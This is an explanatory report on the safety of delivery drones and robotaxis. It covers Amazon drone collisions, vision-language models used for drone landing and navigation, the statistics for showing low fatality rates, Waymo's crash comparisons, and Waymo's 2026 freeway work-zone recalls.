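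Amazon had several chances to prevent the collisions, and these required very different amounts of intelligence. The crane had been on the site for an hour and a half when the crew made its scan. Someone who saw it folded up might have guessed that it would soon be raised, but that takes knowledge from outside flying, like knowing that a loose mattress may slide off a van. Aviation databases would have been less help, because US builders generally have to notify the FAA only of structures above 200 feet. Ordinary obstacle detection on the drone should have been enough, since it can work without identifying the obstacle as a crane.

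The second collision should have been the easiest to prevent. The first drone hit the crane less than two minutes after it began its climb. If the second drone took about as long to reach it, it set off roughly seven minutes after the first stopped sending data. A rule that holds every flight on a route when one drone stops sending data would have kept the second drone on the ground. Amazon paused its Arizona service the next day and planned to resume the day after that (Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*).

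Thin cables have also caused trouble. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 that had just made a delivery in Waco, Texas, struck an overhead internet cable. The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable* quotes Amazon as saying "This was not a crash". The drone had used a feature that brings it down immediately in unexpected situations, according to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*. Amazon has a point, since the feature seems to have worked and nobody was hurt, but the drone needed it only because it had already hit the cable.

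A year later, on 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone delivered a bottle of shampoo in a suburb of Detroit, then clipped a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away and lost a propeller. "All of a sudden I realized it's under a wire," the customer said (Kimmins (2026), in *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*). The drone landed on a neighbour's roof and became tangled in power lines, and the electricity company had to cut the power briefly to remove it (The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*). The FAA is investigating.

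Between those two incidents, in February 2026, another Amazon drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, causing minor damage and a small grass fire (OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026)). FLYING Magazine reports that a pilots' association has used Amazon's failures to argue against Part 108.

In both cable strikes, the drone had already reached the customer's garden safely, so the path it came down was clear of cables. Climbing back up the same path would probably have been safe, provided the wind didn't push the drone aside. Zipline's newer drones and Wing's avoid much of the problem by staying above the garden and lowering the parcel on a line, although the line can catch on something. Amazon's drone comes down to within a few metres of the ground and drops the parcel. It also weighs more than 80 pounds, according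 to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*, so a fall is more serious.

We can't calculate a crash rate from these incidents without knowing how many flights Amazon has made. They matter more because Amazon plans to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, according to Transport Topics' *FAA Probes Amazon Drone Crashes Near Phoenix*. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million deliveries would happen more than once a day.

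### Vision-language models in the air

Researchers have tried general models on several decisions that simple rules handle badly, including where to land. In *LLM-Land* (2025), a small vision-language model describes the scene below in words. A language model with one to two billion parameters then identifies each object and sets a safety distance around it, such as 3 metres for a pedestrian and 5 for a vehicle. A conventional planner keeps the drone at least that far away as it descends. In simulation, the drone had fewer near misses with moving obstacles than one using a conventional vision-based planner. As in a robotaxi that takes hints from a general model, the language model does not steer the vehicle.

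*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) deals with the delay by doing the slow reasoning early, while the flight is still normal. A general model works out which places would make acceptable fallbacks and what kinds of danger to avoid. If a monitor then raises an alarm, a fast planner uses those results immediately. The researchers tested this in simulation and on a real quadcopter. The method suits the contingency ladder well, since a drone has plenty of time to reason in cruise and very little after a propeller fails.

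Other projects have drones follow instructions. In *See, Point, Fly* (2025), a person types a request, a general Gemini model marks a point on the camera image, and simple geometry turns that point into a movement. The drone completed about 94% of simulated tasks and 93% of real ones, without training on flight data. The model ran on a remote server, so the drone needs a working connection for every decision.

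*CognitiveDrone* (2025) tested whether a drone could choose the right target when the instruction required some thought, such as recognising a person or a symbol. A model that turned images and instructions directly into movements succeeded in 59.6% of simulated tasks. Adding a vision-language model that first simplified the instruction raised the success rate to 77.2%. *UAV-VLA* (2025) plans whole missions from satellite pictures and a typed request. Its estimates of where objects were had an average error of 34 metres, which is accurate enough to send a drone to look at a building but not to land beside it.

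These success rates are impressive for such varied tasks but far too low for unsupervised flight over people. Even at 93%, about one task in 14 fails. Newer models may do much better, but a builder still needs to know what the drone does when the model is wrong. In *LLM-Land*, the planner can still avoid obstacles that its own sensors detect. A drone that flies straight to a point the model has marked has less protection from the model's mistakes.

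Delay is often easier to tolerate in a drone than in a car. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up about 3 gigabytes. On a small onboard computer that reads 100 gigabytes a second, generating 40 tokens takes at least 1.2 seconds. A drone cruising at 15 metres a second covers 18 metres in that time, but one hovering above a possible landing site uses only a little charge. A slow answer about where to land is therefore acceptable if the drone has a healthy battery and working motors.

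### Minutes of flight

The computer's weight and power are harder to accommodate. A hovering drone's power rises roughly with its mass to the power of 1.5, because a heavier drone has to push more air down and push it faster. If a drone of mass *m* hovers on *P* watts with *E* watt-hours of usable energy, and its builder adds a computer of mass *k* that draws *c* watts, the flight time in hours is

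*E* / (*P*(1 + *k*/*m*)^1.5 + *c*).

The example is an invented 5-kilogram drone that has 300 usable watt-hours and hovers on 800 watts. A small computer with its mount and cooling might add 250 grams and 25 watts. A 130-watt computer, like the one in the robotaxi example, might add a kilogram. The table also includes a winged drone of the same weight that cruises on 200 watts, on the assumption that its power rises with weight in the same way as the hovering drone's.

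| Drone | No extra computer | Small computer | Large computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 22.5 min | 20.3 min | 15.2 min |
| Winged, in cruise | 90 min | 75 min | 46 min |

The large computer cuts the hovering drone's flight time by a third and the winged drone's by nearly half. In a robotaxi in slow traffic, a 130-watt load reduces the range by only 2.5%.

The hovering drone loses flight time mostly because of the computer's weight. The small computer shortens the flight by 2.2 minutes, and its 250 grams account for about 1.6 of them. Switching the model off until the drone needs it therefore saves little. Power draw matters more on the winged drone, where switching the model off recovers over half of the lost time.

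A computer on the ground avoids these losses but, like a data centre that serves cars, it needs a working link. A drone can't rely on it at the bottom of the contingency ladder, because a lost link is one of the reasons a drone ends up there. A sensible division keeps obstacle detection, energy calculations and a small landing-site model on board and leaves everything else to the ground computer.

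### How much generality each job needs

Drones tend to need less generality than cars, mainly because they encounter fewer people and can usually fly around whatever they can't identify. This advantage is greatest in open air and shrinks as the drone approaches the ground.

Fixed delivery needs little general knowledge between the depot and the customer. In the customer's garden, the drone may meet a washing line, a trampoline, a dog or a child who runs out to catch the parcel. Gardens are nearly as varied as streets, but a company can remove much of the variety by lowering parcels from above, delivering to a marked pad or checking each garden beforehand. If it does, a multi-purpose agent without a large model on board is probably enough. A company that promises to deliver to any garden without seeing it first needs a drone with general knowledge of what gardens contain and how people and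 animals behave in them.

Inspecting a bridge or a power line requires precision more than broad knowledge. The drone has to hold its distance in gusts and detect thin wires, and it can be trained to do both. Recognising an unusual crack may take broad knowledge, but a general model can examine the pictures in the office after the flight. The operator can often keep the public out of the area, which lowers the invented drone's ground risk class from 6 to 1, and a pilot standing nearby can take over.

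Search and rescue benefits most from a general model. Rescuers can't list in advance everything that might show where a missing walker went, and they may change the task during the flight, from "follow the stream" to "look for a red rucksack" to "find somewhere flat enough for a helicopter". The drone therefore comes close to taking on new kinds of task, which a self-driving taxi never has to do.

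The drone poses less risk over empty country. With fewer than five people per square kilometre, the hypothetical drone has a ground risk class of 3, and in quiet airspace it needs only level II. The model can also suggest where to look without controlling the flight. Because a missed sighting can lead to a death while a false one wastes only a few minutes, rescuers should set the model to report doubtful sightings and have a person check them. If the link fails behind a ridge, the drone should keep recording, finish its search pattern while the battery allows, and return using software that does not rely on recognising objects such as rucksacks.

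## Judging whether the system is safe enough

European drone operators work towards a stated limit of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The United States has no such limit for robotaxis, so companies, regulators and cities have to decide what "safe enough" means and what evidence would show it. The evidence each of them needs depends on the decisions they make.

| Who needs to know | Question | Main evidence |
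|---|---|---|
| The company, before each release | Is this version ready for these roads? | A safety case |
| State regulators and insurers | Does the fleet hurt people less often than human drivers do? | Crashes per mile |
| Police, fire crews, road workers | Do the cars follow instructions and keep out of the way? | Records of incidents without a crash |

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its authors start with a broad claim and split it into smaller ones until someone can check each of them. For a robotaxi on freeways, the claim that it does not endanger people working in closed lanes might depend on these:

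- The car has up-to-date information on planned closures. An auditor can compare its map with the road authority's schedule.
- It recognises unplanned closures from cones, signs and parked vehicles. Testers can stage layouts that the software's developers have not seen.
- If it enters a closed lane anyway, it slows down and leaves. Testers can start it inside one.

A good safety case also states in advance what would refute it, such as one car driving through a marked closure. Otherwise the company can dismiss each failure as an exception.

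Waymo says that it checks every new software version against acceptance criteria before release and that its safety case includes an independent analysis of whether this process is appropriate. The goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk", which doesn't specify how much risk is reasonable. Outsiders can't examine the evidence behind each release, so they rely mostly on the crash record, which comes from earlier versions.

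### 275 million miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet must drive to prove a low death rate. If a fleet causes deaths at a rate of *R* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is

(1 − *R*)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *R*, *n* has to be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%. This gives

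*n* ≈ 3/*R*.

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and at that year's pace they passed 275 million within about a week. But the 275-million-mile requirement assumes no deaths, and each death raises the distance required. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the figure for human drivers also includes deaths that a driver could not have prevented.

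| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Even a fleet five times safer than human drivers would have a 45% chance of failing the test, with at least one death in 275 million miles. The required distance also depends on the human death rate used for comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an American rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would cut the distance without a death to 224 million miles. Neither rate is specific to the city streets where robotaxis mostly drive. Waymo makes no claim about deaths alone because, it says, it has driven too few miles to support one.

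### Miles driven on old software

Waymo adds up the miles from all its software versions. It argues that splitting them would weaken the statistics, and that safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Recent miles also dominate the total. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) lists 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, so the fleet drove roughly 100 million in the next six months.

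If Waymo released new software once a month, each version would drive about 17 million miles before being replaced. Even if a version had no deaths over that distance, this would show only that its death rate was less than 16 times the human rate. Each version would therefore be replaced before it had driven far enough to show, from deaths alone, that it was safe enough.

Injury crashes are frequent enough to be more useful. Over 17 million miles, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, would have about 11. A software release that doubled the fleet's rate would probably be noticeable within a month. But a release that made cars drive past school buses that were loading, as one did in 2025, might not change the injury figures.

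Miles driven before a software update are still evidence about abilities the update did not change. They are weak evidence about behaviour the company has changed, and almost no evidence about how the cars will handle a type of road they have not driven. An assessor should ask for mileage broken down by software release and road type, and for tests that compare the new and old versions on the same scenes.

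### Waymo's latest crash figures

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, using police records for surface streets. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages up to June 2026. The intervals are calculated from those counts, treating the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
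|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The figures include every crash in which something hit a moving or waiting Waymo car, whoever was at fault. The reduction varies widely by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, from an expected 404 to 15, and those involving pedestrians fell by 93%. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, and they make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

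In most of those crashes, the other driver probably hit the Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analyzes crash reports from all US operators and finds that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

Earlier peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers found similar reductions. One, covering 7.1 million miles, found an injury crash rate 80% below the human rate. A later one, covering 56.7 million miles, found the largest improvement at junctions. The overall reduction has barely changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, which suggests that pooling the data doesn't conceal a serious decline in safety.

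The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is a 68% reduction, with an interval of roughly 60 to 76%.

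IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was only 35% lower than the human rate, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts the human rate upward in dense areas. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above the human one, but Collision Repair Mag notes that IIHS had data on only about 555,000 Waymo miles there, enough for a handful of crashes.

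### Objections to the comparison

Critics point out that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the limitations of the IIHS study, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Jang found that crashes involving driverless cars were less likely to injure anyone than crashes involving human-driven cars, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of that difference.

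Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a strong reply. Jang's 42% is also about how often a crash causes an injury, so it doesn't reduce the drop in crashes by 42%.

The human benchmark is more open to dispute. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would still be about 74%. San Francisco accounts for over half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. If the benchmark there were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction would still be about 76%.

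Average drivers may be the wrong comparison, since they include people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate a crash rate for them. Insurance data are a partial substitute. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, and 92% fewer than drivers overall.

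Another worry is that companies describe their own crashes. When Jang had a language model read the companies' accounts, it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of 26 crashes where the recorded point of contact showed that it was. An assessor should therefore rely more on the structured fields, such as airbags and points of contact, than on the narrative. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human-driven ones. IIHS wants a standard national system for reporting crashes and mileage.

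The most important limit of both comparisons is that they leave out freeways. They are good evidence that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people, but only on the surface streets of a few cities.

### Tesla and the Chinese operators

No comparable result exists for other companies. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other operator had published enough mileage. Tesla publishes miles between crashes for cars with a driver watching the road, so the figure measures the driver and the software together. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, three large Chinese operators, announce ride counts and distances driven, but there appears to be no public file of Chinese crashes that outsiders could use to check a rate.

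Jang's method doesn't need mileage data because it compares types of crash instead of crash rates. Excluding Waymo's, driverless cars also seldom ran into the vehicle ahead, at about one time in eight, but the sample was so small that the true ratio could be close to one to two. Most of those cars probably belonged to Cruise, which no longer operates. An assessor has no basis for assuming that Tesla and the Chinese companies match Waymo, or that they don't.

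### Thirteen cars in freeway work zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and in 2026 its cars began driving into roadworks. These events test whether a company can repair a fault by updating software. Most of the dates up to June come from Waymo's report to NHTSA for recall 26E035.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned work zones |
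| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars deal with closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Its safety board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | All the affected cars receive new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
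| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Another three |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

One passenger in the Bay Area told The Washington Times (2026), "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge." The filing lists two causes, wrong priorities and a failure to recognise the work zone, which need different fixes. The June update addressed both by improving recognition of work zones, giving them more priority and making a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and enabled remote staff to help more.

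Press accounts differ on when Waymo returned to the freeways. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) dates the return to late July, a month later than the filing does. Both dates could be right if Waymo first drove the freeways without any paying passengers.

The 13 entries happened on only three days. Like the stalls during the power cut, they were not independent, so they are closer to three failures than to 13. A fleet can also go weeks without an entry because its routes have no badly marked closures.

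Suppose no car entered a closed lane between 25 June and 1 October, which is 14 weeks. By the same reasoning as for deaths, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that days with an entry come less often than about once every five weeks. That would be better than the spring, which had three such days in just over five weeks, but it would be far from proof that the problem was solved. Waymo may also have driven fewer freeway miles at first.

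### The autumn recall and California's order

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway service an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Its order took effect on 11 November and became public six days later. The order covers both rides and driverless testing, and lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

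*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the nationwide pause affected five of Waymo's 13 operating areas. On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, including its newer generation. Rivers reports no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

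The cars may have entered closed lanes in the autumn for the same reason as before, or for new reasons. Either way, neither the April restrictions and improvements nor the June software had kept them out. A company that has just repaired a fault like this should stage closures that its engineers didn't design, with police cars, contradictory signs and missing cones, before its cars return to the road. Staged tests can cover more layouts in a week than a fleet would meet in months.

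Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry. The cars' good record with pedestrians suggests that the real risk is much lower, but that record comes from slower streets.

### An officer who goes out of sight

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for cars that failed to stay stopped at police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

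According to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, the fault affects software released before 17 September. A car could stop correctly for an officer and then enter the junction without permission. This suggests that the software followed the instruction only while the officer was visible. A human driver would assume that an officer hidden behind a passing lorry still wants the traffic to wait.

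Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. The repair may well work, but nobody outside the company has published evidence on whether it does. The software needs a good rule for when an officer's instruction ends, and a test in which one lorry hides the officer would not show whether it has such a rule. A useful test would vary how long the officer is hidden and what hides them, and would include cases where the officer walks away and where a second officer takes over.

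### Few crashes, basic mistakes

Waymo's cars avoid most injury crashes but still make mistakes that a learner driver probably wouldn't. Both can be true for several reasons.

Most crashes happen in familiar situations. Of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo would expect from human drivers, 404 are between vehicles at junctions. People have such crashes because they speed, drink, get tired or look away. A robotaxi does none of these things, so it can gain a large safety advantage over human drivers without understanding unusual situations.

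The mistakes happen in situations that are rare per mile and depend on what other people intend. Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break in California, when a police car swerved across the lanes with its lights on. He slowed down and stayed back because he thought the officer probably didn't want to be overtaken. He says driving is as much about social behaviour as about rules. Cars can be excellent at avoiding objects and still be unable to infer what people intend.

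Good collision avoidance also keeps such mistakes out of the crash statistics. A car that drives into a work zone but steers around the workers isn't counted as a crash. Neither is one that blocks an ambulance, as some did during the San Francisco power cut, even if the delay harms the patient.

How much these failures should count against the crash record is a matter of judgement. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, says in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo likewise cites a RAND study which found that waiting for a much safer system can lead to more deaths than deploying one that is slightly safer than human drivers.

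These are good reasons not to take the whole fleet off the road over 11 closed-lane incidents. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. But a low average doesn't protect a road worker when a robotaxi enters a closed lane, and the company can reduce that risk without giving up the benefit elsewhere. An assessor should therefore set separate limits for specific dangerous behaviours, such as entering a work zone or disobeying an officer, and apply them even when the overall crash rate is low.

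When a fleet breaks one of these limits, the restriction should match the failure. California's order did this reasonably well by closing the freeways to Waymo and leaving the surface streets open. The order doesn't contradict the crash record, which never covered freeways. This approach can also protect a company from an overreaction, since a failure on one type of road is weak grounds for banning its cars from another where they have a long and good record.

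### Questions for a developer

1. Which roads, speeds and weather does your crash record cover, and does the service you propose go beyond them?
2. How many miles has the current software driven, and what did you change since the version that drove most of the others?
3. Which human drivers do you compare yourself with, and what is the result without each of your adjustments?
4. How do the figures look for outcomes that don't depend on having a passenger on board?
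5. Per million miles, how often do your cars enter closed areas, disobey an officer, delay an emergency vehicle or block a lane for more than two minutes?
6. On how many separate occasions did those incidents happen, and how many cars made the same mistake each time?
7. After your last repair, which variants of the failure did you test, and did anyone other than the engineers who made the repair choose them?
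8. When an officer, a sign or a remote helper gives a car an instruction, what ends it?
9. What would make you withdraw a claim in your safety case, and which roads would you then stop using?
10. Who outside the company can check the mileage, the incident logs and the evidence for the next release?
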